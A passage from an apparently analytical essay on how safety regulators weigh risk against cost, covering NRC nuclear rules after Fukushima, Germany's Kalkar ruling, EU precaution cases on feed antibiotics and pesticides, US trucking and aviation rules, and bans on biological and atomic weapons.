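In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to decide whether American plants, which met its existing rules, were still adequately safe. An NRC task force concluded that the plants could keep running but recommended that the Commission redefine adequate protection to cover such disasters.

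The Commission issued three orders in March 2012. One required every plant to keep portable pumps, generators and other equipment for cooling the fuel if a disaster disabled its normal systems. Another required reliable vents at 31 reactors with containments similar in design to those at Fukushima. The NRC based these two orders on adequate protection, so it did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the cost.

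The third order required better instruments for measuring the water level in the pools that store spent fuel. During the Japanese accident, officials feared that a pool was boiling dry and had no reliable way to check. The Commission called the instruments a significant improvement, but it neither based the order on adequate protection nor made the usual cost-benefit finding. Instead, it exempted the order from the backfit rule. The instruments were probably a sensible precaution, but the four questions constrain a regulator less than they appear to if it can exempt its own orders from the rule.

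In 2012 NRC staff recommended fitting filters to the vents, to trap radioactive material if operators had to release gas after the fuel had melted. Their calculations did not show that the benefits exceeded the cost, so they relied partly on qualitative reasons, such as the value of another layer of defence. In 2013 the Commission required vents that would work in a severe accident, judging that the safety improvement justified the cost. It sent the filter proposal for further study and dropped it in 2015.

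In 2019 the commissioners disagreed about what "adequate" protection means, though they had the same legal standard and the same new studies of flood and earthquake hazards. Staff had drafted a permanent rule requiring plants to protect their emergency equipment against the hazards identified in those studies, including some worse than the plants had been designed for. The Commission voted three to two to remove that requirement and leave the matter to reviews of individual plants. The majority did not accept that adequate protection required it at every plant. The minority thought the decision ignored one of the main lessons of Fukushima.

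### Does "adequate" hide a judgment about cost?

Critics suspect that the NRC considers cost first and then calls a plant adequate if improving it would be too expensive. The agency's treatment of older plants gives them some support, because it is hard to explain why an old reactor is safe without a device that every new one needs to be safe. According to a 1979 NRC memorandum, the most serious questions about adequate protection arise when the Commission requires an improvement for one class of plants and exempts others. The NRC's *Receipt of Petition for Director's Decision* records that Jo Anne Bier Beemon, a Michigan resident, petitioned the agency in 1989 on behalf of a local group to make the old Big Rock Point plant meet all current safety criteria, alleging that the NRC and the plant's owner had improperly used cost-benefit criteria.

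The Union of Concerned Scientists argued in court that the 1988 backfit rule needed objective criteria for "adequate protection", because otherwise the NRC could let cost affect the definition without admitting it. Judge Mikva disagreed in the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1989), noting that Congress had not defined the phrase or told the NRC to define it. He accepted that reactors vary too much and technology changes too quickly for a fixed formula, and he thought engineers could give the phrase meaning case by case. The group itself had conceded that the standard must evolve.

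Mikva was also reviewing the rule as written and left room for challenges to how the NRC applied it. Such challenges are difficult because, while a court can reject a decision that openly relies on cost, it seldom has grounds to reject an engineer's statement that a risk is acceptable.

Some of the critics' evidence has an innocent explanation. Under the two-tier system, the NRC can lawfully require a device in new plants as an extra precaution and exempt old ones because of cost, as Williams's example shows. Unequal treatment is suspicious only when the NRC claims that new plants need the device for adequate protection. The Commission also sometimes uses the first tier even when this is expensive for the industry, as it did in the Fukushima orders. But the NRC licensed about a hundred reactors, so it has a strong reason not to declare them all inadequate, and it could act on that reason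 without mentioning money.

The secrecy is hard to prove and may matter less than the discretion that makes it possible. EPA faces the same problem when it sets a limit for soot, but it has to publish a number and connect it with health studies, while the NRC can find a plant adequately safe without publishing one. A legislature could limit this discretion by setting a numerical ceiling on risk, though people would then argue about the risk estimates instead.

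### Germany's Kalkar decision

German law has a stricter test for the same judgment. Under section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act, authorities may license a plant only if the operator has taken the precautions against damage required by "the state of science and technology". In 1972 the Federal Administrative Court held that the Act's purpose of protecting people takes priority over its purpose of promoting nuclear power.

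The Federal Constitutional Court interpreted section 7 in August 1978, in a case about a fast breeder reactor, which produces more plutonium fuel than it consumes. The reactor was under construction at Kalkar, near the Dutch border, and a farmer living nearby had challenged its first construction permit. The administrative court hearing his case doubted that such a vague law could authorise such a dangerous technology, and asked the Constitutional Court to decide.

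The Constitutional Court distinguished three standards in German technical law. The mildest requires what most practitioners already accept. A stricter one, the state of technology, requires the most advanced methods available, even if few companies use them. The strictest, the state of science and technology, requires whatever precautions the latest scientific knowledge shows to be necessary. If engineers cannot yet provide those precautions, the authorities must refuse the licence.

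The German rule is stricter than OSHA's feasibility limit. Suppose scientists conclude that the example plant needs the upgrade, but nobody has made it work. OSHA's approach would let the plant run with the best controls available, while the German rule would keep it closed. In this sense Kalkar puts safety ahead of both cost and feasibility, and the applicant bears the consequences if the technology isn't ready.

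The court held that a licence requires serious damage to be practically excluded, judged by the best scientific knowledge. It did not require absolute safety. It reasoned that human knowledge is limited, so the state could hardly license any technology if legislators had to exclude every possible danger to life. The court treated any uncertainty beyond the limits of "practical reason" as a residual risk that all citizens must bear as part of living in society.

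"Practical reason" also leaves room for judgment, and the court gave no probability at which it applies. In a 1985 case about a plant planned at Wyhl, the Federal Administrative Court left it mainly to the licensing authorities to decide whose doubts are reasonable when experts disagree. It told them to consider dangers that scientists suspected but had not proved, as well as those that experience had confirmed. That goes well beyond what OSHA must do after the Benzene decision. But a German official who wants to license a plant can still call the remaining doubts unreasonable, much as an American official can call the protection adequate.

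The Constitutional Court also held that the choice whether to have nuclear power at all was important enough to belong to the legislature, which had made it validly in the 1959 Act. Legislators might have to reconsider that choice if later developments undermined its basis. The court accepted vague wording for the safety standard because a fixed technical rule would go out of date, while a standard tied to current science tightens as knowledge improves. It also upheld the authorities' discretion to refuse a licence even when the applicant has met every condition.

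The ruling let the Kalkar breeder reactor proceed, and it was essentially finished by the mid-1980s, but it never ran. The state government of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against the reactor and withheld the remaining permits. The federal government abandoned the project in 1991, after it had cost about 7 billion marks.

In 2002 the German parliament banned new commercial nuclear plants, which until then could be licensed if they passed a strict test that did not consider cost. After Fukushima it set closing dates for the existing plants, and the last three shut in April 2023. The Constitutional Court largely upheld the faster schedule in 2016. It held that parliament could respond to the accident even though nobody had found a new danger in German plants, but that the state owed compensation for some lost investments and production rights. In 2021 the government agreed to pay four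 utilities about €2.4 billion.

### The American reforms of 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, political pressure in the United States has favored building more reactors. The ADVANCE Act, which Joe Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting nuclear power or its benefits to society. The Act also reduced licensing fees and created prizes for new technology, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026). It did not change the adequate protection requirement in section 182(a).

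Donald Trump's Executive Order 14300 of 23 May 2025 went further. It gave the NRC 18 months to rewrite its regulations and set an 18-month deadline for decisions on new reactors, as POWER's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) describes. Under the order, the NRC must also consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. The Atomic Energy Commission refused to do something close to this in 1973. An executive order can't override section 182(a), so the NRC may lawfully consider these benefits when it designs procedures or decides on extra precautions, but not when it decides what protection is adequate.

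The NRC's repeal of its aircraft rule follows this distinction. Since 2009, the NRC had required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large airliner striking the plant. A final rule issued in 2026 will eventually end that requirement. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Moves to Again Sunset Aircraft Impact Assessment Rule* (2026) reports the agency's reasoning that the assessment is not needed for adequate protection, that other rules cover the hazard as far as necessary, and that the costs outweigh the safety benefit. According to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the NRC had never claimed that adequate protection required the assessment. The agency could therefore remove it without changing the first tier. A later Commission can undo second-tier precautions in this way if it weighs the same costs and benefits differently.

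The proposal on radiation is more contentious. For decades the NRC has required plants to keep exposures below fixed limits and also "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA). ALARA takes cost into account, so in principle a plant need not spend heavily to avoid a tiny dose. In July 2026 the NRC proposed to abolish ALARA and rely on the fixed limits. In an interview for Federal News Network's *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, compared ALARA to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. He said the change would make the rules clearer without changing the safety standard, and linked the reforms to the demand for electricity from AI data centres and industry.

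Yet the NRC declined to set a dose below which radiation counts as safe. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) explains that the agency kept the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose, however small. On that model, a plant that lets exposures rise toward the limit will cause some additional cancers. In The Daily Record's *US nuclear power regulator proposes changing rule protecting people from radiation* (2026), Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists says the proposal would expose people to more radiation "just to save the nuclear industry money".

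The dose limits, 5 rem a year for workers and 0.1 rem for members of the public, would allow substantial risk if people received the full dose. A common estimate is that each rem adds about 5 in 10,000 to a person's risk of fatal cancer. At that rate, someone who received 0.1 rem from a plant every year for 70 years would face an added risk of about 3.5 in 1,000, some 35 times the level EPA presumed acceptable in its benzene rule. A worker who received 5 rem a year for 45 years would face an added risk of roughly one in ten. Actual exposures are far lower, partly because of ALARA.

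Nieh did not expect existing plants to change much, and much of their shielding is already built. The effect could be greater on new reactors, whose designers would have less reason to aim below the limits. Some specialists still think ALARA had become a poor rule. Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, said in Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) that ALARA was a fair idea but had forced companies into ever stricter measures. Her objection is partly to how inspectors applied the word "reasonable", and the NRC could have addressed that by defining the word more tightly.

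The NRC says the dose limits are enough for adequate protection. If so, it may drop ALARA because of its cost, as it dropped the aircraft rule. But its finding that the limits are enough must not depend on cost. A court reviewing the final rule would probably ask why limits that once came with a duty to reduce doses further are adequate without it.

### Whether the standard itself has changed

The wording has not changed. Other NRC reforms of 2026 also keep the finding of "reasonable assurance of adequate protection", the phrase the agency uses in licensing decisions. They include a new licensing framework for advanced reactors, completed in March, and a July proposal to revise most of the rules for building and running plants. The July proposal could save the industry up to $1.86 billion, according to the American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp*. Because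 the D.C. Circuit found the Act's meaning clear in 1987, the NRC cannot simply adopt a new interpretation that includes cost in the definition of adequate protection.

The meaning of "adequate protection" for a reactor could still change. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes a provision in the July proposal that would focus safety assessments on "credible, realistic risks". Designers must protect a plant most carefully against the accidents it is designed to withstand. If regulators drop an accident from that list as unrealistic, a reactor can meet the adequate protection standard with fewer safeguards. This may be right where old rules assumed accidents that a new design cannot have. But before 2011, few American regulators considered it realistic that several reactors could lose all power at once.

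In October 2026, the NRC completed two more rules that change how it reaches its decisions. The first lets applicants use test data from reactors built under Energy Department or military programmes. After public comments, the agency revised this rule to make clear that applicants must still meet every safety requirement, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The second sets time limits of six to 18 months for hearings in which the public contests a licence. The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reports that these hearings will begin before NRC staff finish their technical review, and that the standards for a licence stay the same.

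The order's 18 months ran out on 23 November 2026. Officials had expected the radiation and licensing rules to be final around the turn of the year or soon after. The NRC has been losing staff, and Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that interns and fellows would replace the agency's most experienced people, who were leaving. In November the Commission also narrowed the role of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026). The Supreme Court listed that committee's investigation as one of the safeguards it relied on in 1961, when it trusted regulators to ignore the money already spent on the reactor near Detroit.

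## Declared priorities that still allow weighing in European Union health law and US transport law

The D.C. Circuit kept cost out of the definition of adequate protection even though the Atomic Energy Act does not explicitly rank safety above cost. Explicit rankings have had less effect in European Union health law and US transport law. EU courts hold that public health takes precedence over economic interests, and US transport statutes call safety the "highest priority", but regulators in both systems may still weigh safety against cost, and sometimes must.

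### Antibiotics in animal feed

For many years European farmers added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and pass that resistance to people, leaving doctors without a treatment for some dangerous infections. In December 1998 the Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, banned four of these antibiotics as feed additives, although nobody had yet proved that their use in feed caused resistance in humans. It left four others on the market.

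The Council relied on the precautionary principle, which lets public authorities act against a risk before they know how real or serious it is. The EU's treaties make it a basis of environmental policy, and the courts also apply it to human health. Pfizer, the world's only producer of virginiamycin, and Alpharma, Europe's largest supplier of bacitracin zinc, challenged the ban. They first asked for it to be suspended while the case continued. The president of the Court of First Instance, then the lower of the EU's two main courts, refused in June 1999. According to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999), he ruled that economic interests "cannot outweigh the need to protect public health".

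The companies lost again in September 2002, when the court upheld the ban in two judgments issued on the same day. It repeated that health takes precedence but also set out what the authorities must do before relying on that precedence.

### The evidence that precaution requires

The companies accused the Council of trying to eliminate all risk. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance agreed that this would have been unlawful. Nobody can prove that an antibiotic in feed will never do harm, so a regulator who demanded proof of zero risk could ban anything. A precautionary measure must address a risk that the available science adequately supports, not one based on conjecture, but the science need not be conclusive.

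Experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as the data and the urgency allow. Political authorities then decide how much risk society should accept, considering how severe the harm would be and whether it would be reversible. They must aim for a high level of health protection, though not necessarily the highest that is technically possible. EU law leaves officials to decide how much risk justifies action, much as section 109 of the Clean Air Act leaves EPA's administrator to set the permitted level of a pollutant.

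The EU can impose a ban even if the scientific assessment does not favour one. Its expert committee had found too little evidence that virginiamycin was a risk and had not advised withdrawing it. According to the court's press release, reprinted in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), the Council could depart from this advice because elected governments carry the political responsibility. But it first had to examine the evidence carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning, and it could disagree only to protect health.

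Nobody had asked the committee about bacitracin zinc, and researchers had published very little on whether resistance to it could spread to people. The court still upheld the ban, because the Council could reason from better-studied antibiotics to all those used by both farmers and doctors. An American court had rejected this kind of reasoning when it threw out OSHA's limits for 428 chemicals. The EU's standard for precaution is much easier to meet, although it still requires some evidence about the class of substances.

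### How the *Pfizer* court weighed health against cost

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the court had to reconcile the precedence of health with proportionality, a general principle of EU law. Under that principle, a measure must suit its aim, be no more burdensome than necessary, and not cause disadvantages out of proportion to the aim. Pfizer also argued that the Council had done the cost-benefit analysis badly. The Council did not dispute that it had to do one, and the court described such analysis as a particular expression of proportionality in decisions about risk.

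The court first asked whether the ban was manifestly unsuitable. Industry groups argued that the ban could increase resistance, because animals raised without growth promoters would fall ill more often and need larger doses as treatment. The best evidence came from Sweden, which had banned antibiotics as feed additives in 1986. Animal health suffered for about three years, but farmers improved hygiene and total antibiotic use fell. Productivity eventually recovered except in pig farming, where it stayed 2 per cent lower. According to the reports before the court, pig farmers lost 74 million kronor in income and poultry farmers lost 12 million. Sweden was an imperfect guide, because it produced at most 1.5 per cent of the Community's livestock and kept its animals less densely than countries such as Denmark. The court still found the evidence sufficient, because the companies had to show a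 manifest error.

The court then looked for a less burdensome alternative. Pfizer suggested waiting for more research, as the United States and Australia had chosen to do, or phasing the drug out. The court answered that antibiotic resistance is practically irreversible, so a delay could make the harm permanent. It added that societies may reasonably differ over how much risk they accept.

The judges applied the precedence of health only when they compared the ban's disadvantages with its purpose. They held that public health must carry more weight than economic considerations, and that protecting it can justify even substantial losses for particular businesses. If health had lexical priority, they could have ended their analysis there. But they also noted that farmers could raise animals without antibiotics, that the ban was provisional, and that it had a six-month transition period in the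 countries that still allowed virginiamycin.

Finally, the court compared the ban with doing nothing. Pfizer said that about half of the EU's livestock farmers used virginiamycin, and Spanish producers of pork and beef expected to lose about €30 million. The court said the Council had weighed farm profitability against public health. National reports had already examined the economic effects, so the Council had not ignored them. The court again gave health greater weight and found no manifest error, noting that farmers could still use the four permitted antibiotics.

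In *Pfizer*, the precedence of health therefore means that health counts heavily in a balancing test. The Council had to know what the ban would cost, and a court could in theory strike down a ban whose cost was plainly excessive. In practice, the weight given to health and the narrow review for manifest error make that unlikely. The court relied repeatedly on the existence of alternatives to Pfizer's drug, a fact that would not have mattered under a standard that ignored cost. Pfizer might have had a better chance if farmers had needed its drug to produce meat.

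### When only health counts

Two months later the same court described the precedence of health more strictly. *Artegodan v Commission* (2002) concerned several appetite suppressants, including phentermine. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, had ordered member states to withdraw them from the market because it judged that they did not work well enough. According to the court's press release, the Court of First Instance held that the precedence of public health requires authorities to consider only health. They must also reassess a medicine when new data cast doubt on its safety or effectiveness, and apply the precautionary principle if the science remains uncertain.

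This comes close to a cost-blind standard. The difference from *Pfizer* probably reflects the legislation, since EU law made quality, safety and effectiveness the tests for a medicine, while the feed ban belonged to agricultural policy. Even with cost excluded, the authorities still had to weigh a medicine's health benefits against its health risks, because a drug that helps some patients can harm others.

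The manufacturers won, even though the applicable rule put health above every economic interest. The court held that the Commission had no power to make the decisions. It also held that the legal conditions for withdrawal were not met, because the experts had changed how they judged obesity treatments but had no new data about these drugs. The European Court of Justice (2003), the EU's highest court, dismissed the Commission's appeal solely because the Commission had lacked the power to act.

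### Pesticides and the duty to examine consequences

In February 2000, while the antibiotics cases were pending, the Commission published a communication on how it would use the precautionary principle. It said that measures should be proportionate, consistent with similar measures and open to revision as the science develops. It also said that officials should examine the potential benefits and costs of both action and inaction, with an economic analysis where appropriate and feasible. The Commission accepted that health takes precedence over economic considerations, and it included public acceptability and other effects that have no price in the comparison.

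A communication is not legislation, but the EU courts hold the Commission to guidelines it sets for itself. Two cases about bees show how much that can matter. In 2013 the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids, insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds, after the European Food Safety Authority identified risks to bees. Later that year it restricted another insecticide, fipronil. Bayer and Syngenta challenged the neonicotinoid restrictions, and BASF challenged those on fipronil.

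The General Court, as the Court of First Instance is now called, decided both cases on 17 May 2018. In *Bayer CropScience v Commission* it upheld the neonicotinoid restrictions. The Commission had to show that later developments had undermined the earlier finding that the insecticides met the conditions for approval, but it did not have to prove that they were harming bee colonies. On costs, the court held that officials must find out and consider the positive and negative effects of acting and of doing nothing, but need not estimate them precisely.

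In *BASF Agro v Commission*, the court annulled most of the fipronil restrictions because the Commission had not examined their consequences at all. Under the two rulings, a regulator must consider costs, but a rough assessment is enough. The regulator can then give health or the environment far more weight than money, but it cannot skip the assessment by invoking precaution.

Bayer appealed, and the European Court of Justice dismissed the appeal in May 2021, confirming that the Commission may act while scientists still disagree about the extent of a risk. The Commission had already extended the restrictions in 2018 to ban all outdoor use of the three insecticides.

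The pesticide legislation has more than one aim. Its eighth recital, which the European Court of Justice (2019) quoted in another case, states the aim of ensuring "a high level of protection" for health and the environment while safeguarding the competitiveness of European agriculture. Another recital puts protection ahead of improving crop production when governments authorise products. EU legislators can settle such conflicts in advance by banning a practice, as the AI Act does for certain uses of AI, but the courts can review bans for proportionality too.

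### What "highest priority" means in US transport law

US transport statutes put safety first in similarly strong language, but the surrounding text weakens that priority. Title 49 of the US Code, section 40101(d), directs the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to consider several matters as being in the public interest when it regulates air safety. The first is "assigning, maintaining, and enhancing safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce", but the list also includes encouraging civil aeronautics. A parallel list for the Department of Transportation's economic regulation of airlines calls safety the highest priority too, but also includes low-priced services.

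The law on trucks and buses is similar. Congress created the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) in 1999. Section 113(b) of title 49 provides that the agency "shall consider the assignment and maintenance of safety as the highest priority". The operative verb is "consider", and the section sets no maximum risk and does not forbid the agency to consider other factors. Other sections on motor carriers expressly require it to consider cost.

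One of these, section 31136, requires minimum safety standards for commercial vehicles. These standards must ensure, among other things, that driving does not harm drivers' physical condition. Before issuing them, the agency must consider costs and benefits as far as this is practicable and consistent with the law's purposes. Section 31502, which covers drivers' hours, also requires the agency to consider costs and benefits, but without that qualification.

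### Truck drivers' hours

In April 2003 FMCSA raised the driving limit for truck drivers from 10 hours to 11, but increased the time they had to spend off duty beforehand from 8 hours to 10. Drivers could also restart their weekly count of hours after 34 hours off, which let some of them work more in a week than before. Public Citizen, which had defeated FDA's exception for trivial cancer risks, challenged the rule with other safety organisations.

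The D.C. Circuit struck down the rule in *Public Citizen v. Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration* (2004) because FMCSA had not considered the rule's effect on drivers' health, which section 31136 required it to do. The court did not find that 11 hours was too dangerous for a law that made safety the highest priority. The agency had argued that it considered drivers' health throughout, because tired or sick drivers cause crashes. The court answered that how drivers' health affects crashes is a different question from how the rule affects drivers' health. For example, a schedule might damage a driver's heart over twenty years without ever causing a crash.

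The court therefore enforced a duty to consider drivers' health. The judges said they were not reading the statute to protect drivers' health to the exclusion of other factors. FMCSA could have examined the harm to drivers and decided that other considerations outweighed it, as long as it gave good reasons.

The court also doubted FMCSA's reasons for allowing an eleventh hour of driving. The agency had cited research showing that drivers' performance declines after about eight hours at work, but its cost-benefit model left out the effect of long driving hours because nobody knew how large it was. The judges observed that not knowing the size of an effect does not justify treating it as zero. This criticism applies to balancing in general, since a regulator who leaves out effects that are hard to measure will usually underestimate the danger.

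Congress reacted within three months by keeping the rule in force for up to a year while FMCSA wrote a new one. The agency readopted the 11-hour limit in 2005 after considering drivers' health. The D.C. Circuit struck that limit down in 2007, mainly because the agency had not given the public a chance to comment on changes to its model of crash risk. FMCSA restored the limit again, and kept it after a review in 2011. It said the evidence that a 10-hour limit would be safer was not compelling, and that an 11-hour limit could well bring higher net benefits. The court upheld that decision in 2013.

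Section 113(b) did not stop FMCSA from counting the value of an extra hour of hauling freight. Public Citizen's first victory usefully forced the agency to study a harm it had neglected, but the main limit on driving hours survived ten years of litigation. A legislature that wanted a stricter result would have had to write the maximum hours, or a ban on considering cost, into the statute.

### Child seats on aircraft

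The FAA's refusal to require child seats raises a different problem, because the argument against the rule was that it would kill more people than it saved. US airlines let children under two fly free on an adult's lap, but an adult cannot hold on to a child in a crash or severe turbulence. After an unrestrained infant died in the 1989 crash of a United Airlines jet at Sioux City, Iowa, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, urged the FAA to require restraints suited to a child's size.

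Requiring child seats for infants on aircraft would have made parents buy another ticket. The FAA expected some families to drive instead, which is much more dangerous per mile. In a 1995 report to Congress, it estimated that a requirement would save about five infants on aircraft over ten years but lead to about 82 more deaths on the roads. In 1998 the agency asked for public comments on a possible rule. It abandoned the idea in August 2005, again citing the danger of driving, but continued to advise parents to use a child seat.

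In announcing the decision, the FAA compared the nearly 43,000 deaths on American roads in 2004 with the 13 on commercial flights. This comparison proves little, because Americans travel much farther by car than by plane and most car journeys are too short to fly. The estimate of 82 deaths is more relevant, but it depends on the number of families expected to drive instead of fly. The Safety Board doubted that so many would, and airlines could have offered cheaper seats for infants.

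The FAA estimated that the requirement would save five lives and cause 82 road deaths. The second figure would have to be about sixteen times too high for the requirement to break even. In *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children Traveling on Commercial Airplanes* (2003), Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman independently estimated that a requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in the air, close to the FAA's figure. They found that it would increase deaths overall if more than about 5 to 10 per cent of the affected families switched to driving. That threshold varied with their assumptions about trip distance, drivers and how well the restraints work, but they thought it unlikely to exceed 15 per cent. Their results support the FAA's concern that a shift to driving would cancel the benefit, but do not confirm its estimate of 82 deaths.

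The ordinary economic objection was stronger. Newman and colleagues estimated that each extra dollar per family round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death, even if nobody switched to driving. At $200 a trip, that comes to about $1.3 billion for each life saved. At the Department of Transportation's current value of $14.2 million a life, the requirement would be worthwhile only if it cost a family about $2 or less per trip. An agency that weighed costs against benefits could therefore have rejected it without considering road deaths.

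But the economic objection is hard to reconcile with a statute that makes safety the highest priority, whereas the FAA could cite the road deaths to argue that refusing the requirement was safer. This gives an agency a reason to look for safety effects in rules it already considers too expensive. The effect on road deaths was plausible, specific and testable. Industry could make a similar argument about almost any rule by claiming that compliance costs harm health, as it did without success in *Whitman*. If regulators accepted such claims without evidence, they would again be balancing safety against cost. The judges in *Pfizer* examined the claim that a ban would increase resistance and found the evidence too weak.

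Section 40101(d) makes safety the highest priority "in air commerce", which adds a further difficulty. A narrow reading would favour the requirement, which would save five infants in the air, and leave the road deaths to other agencies. The FAA took the wider view and counted the road deaths too. That seems right if the priority is meant to save lives, since a family that can no longer afford to fly may be killed driving instead. The same reasoning would apply to a ban on powerful AI if the banned systems could have prevented deaths from other causes.

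Even after counting those deaths, the government still has to decide what to do about them. Families would switch to driving because they had to pay for the extra seat, so the number of road deaths depends on how much they are charged. Congress could have required airlines to give infants a free seat and let the airlines recover the cost from all passengers. Each fare would have risen slightly, and parents would have had much less reason to drive.

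## Bans on making weapons, and rules for dangerous virus research

Few legislators would give up the benefits of air travel, freight and farming for safety, even when their statutes put safety first. Weapons that could kill millions of people have fewer defenders, and the laws on biological and nuclear weapons forbid people to make them, even if they promise never to use them. Civilian research that makes viruses more dangerous could also cause a catastrophe. But since 2014 the US government has alternated between weighing the risks of this research against its benefits and cutting off its funding, and has mostly not restricted privately funded work.

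### Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of biological weapons but still let countries make and store them. The Biological Weapons Convention banned making and storing them too. It opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Biological Weapons Convention*.

Under Article I, each member state agrees "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological agents or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful justification, such as preventing disease or protecting people against it. The ban also covers weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. It has no exception for emergencies, so a country may not make these weapons even to answer a biological attack. It binds governments as well as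 private citizens.

Article I restricts biological agents by purpose rather than by a list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but may not grow the same strain in quantities that only a weapons programme would need. The article applies to agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it covers a virus built from synthetic DNA, a technique that did not exist when the treaty was negotiated. Because the test depends on purpose, an inspector cannot tell from a vial of anthrax alone whether its owner is breaking the treaty. Article I also forbids development but does not mention research, and states can disagree about where research ends and development begins.

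The purpose test leaves some room for judgment but none for weighing costs against benefits. A government may argue that it needs a certain quantity of anthrax for vaccine tests, but not that a weapon is worth having.

### How US criminal law applies the ban

In 1990, Congress extended the treaty's ban to individuals through the Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act. Under section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, anyone who knowingly develops, produces or possesses a biological agent for use as a weapon can go to prison for life. In October 2001, Congress added a lesser offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, for possessing an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose does not reasonably justify. Prosecutors therefore do not have to prove that the owner planned an attack. "Bona fide research" counts as a peaceful purpose, and Congress declared in the 1990 Act that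 it did not intend to restrict peaceful science.

The owner's purpose matters less under two neighbouring sections. Section 175b makes it a crime to possess certain listed pathogens, known as select agents, without registering with the government, whatever the owner's reasons. Section 175c, which Congress added in 2004, forbids anyone to make, synthesise or possess the smallpox virus without the authority of the Secretary of Health and Human Services. The ban covers vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, and the minimum sentence is 25 years. All these sections apply to privately funded laboratories.

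The smallpox ban shows how hard it is to define a dangerous organism without referring to its purpose. It covers any virus that can cause human smallpox, and any derivative of the main smallpox virus that contains more than 85 per cent of its gene sequence. Biologists worried that this definition might cover close natural relatives, including the virus used in the smallpox vaccine, until the Justice Department interpreted it more narrowly in 2008. Police and laboratories can measure the 85 per cent threshold, but a small change in a virus's genes can greatly change how dangerous it is.

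### The ban on private atomic weapons

Section 2122 of Title 42 of the U.S. Code makes it unlawful for anyone, inside or outside the United States, to knowingly take part in developing, making or possessing an atomic weapon. An offender faces at least 25 years in prison and a fine of up to $2 million. The minimum rises to 30 years for using the weapon or threatening to use it, and to life if anybody dies. Congress set these penalties in a 2004 law that also applied them to smallpox, and a bill to ban artificial superintelligence would use the penalties for atomic weapons.

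The US government is exempt from the ban and makes atomic weapons itself. The president may authorise the Defense Department to produce them, under a provision published by GovInfo. Section 2122 therefore gives the government a monopoly, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention bans governments from having biological weapons too. A private company cannot escape either ban by showing that its weapon would be safe or useful.

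The definition on GovInfo limits atomic weapons to devices using atomic energy whose "principal purpose" is to serve as a weapon, a prototype or a test device, or to help develop one. This excludes a reactor that produces plutonium as a by-product. The reactor's owner needs a licence, and normally faces up to ten years in prison for operating without one. Congress could therefore punish private bomb-making severely without giving up nuclear electricity.

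### Virus research from 2011 to 2024

A purpose test does little to prevent accidents. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know which mutations health officials should look for in wild viruses. Since that purpose was peaceful, neither Article I nor section 175 prohibited the work. Critics feared that a virus made more transmissible by such experiments, which became known as gain-of-function research, might escape and start a pandemic.

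Scientists disagreed enormously about the size of that risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of such work in one laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic, and would cause an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the danger far smaller, about one pandemic in 33 billion years. At the Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million a life, even 2,000 expected deaths a year would amount to an annual cost of about $28 billion per laboratory, which no flu experiment could plausibly justify. On Fouchier's figure, the risk of a pandemic that killed 1.4 billion people would add only about $600,000 a year to the experiment's cost. The result of an agency's cost-benefit analysis would therefore depend mainly on which scientist's estimate it accepted.

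In October 2014, after federal laboratories had mishandled anthrax and bird flu, the Obama administration temporarily stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause, which initially affected 18 projects, gave officials time to study the risks and benefits. Agency heads could exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, soon let several projects resume. The government asked privately funded laboratories to pause too, but did not require it.

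NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework for reviewing research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Reviewers had to judge, among other things, whether the benefits to society justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. The framework was a balancing test, and it applied only to research that the department proposed to fund.

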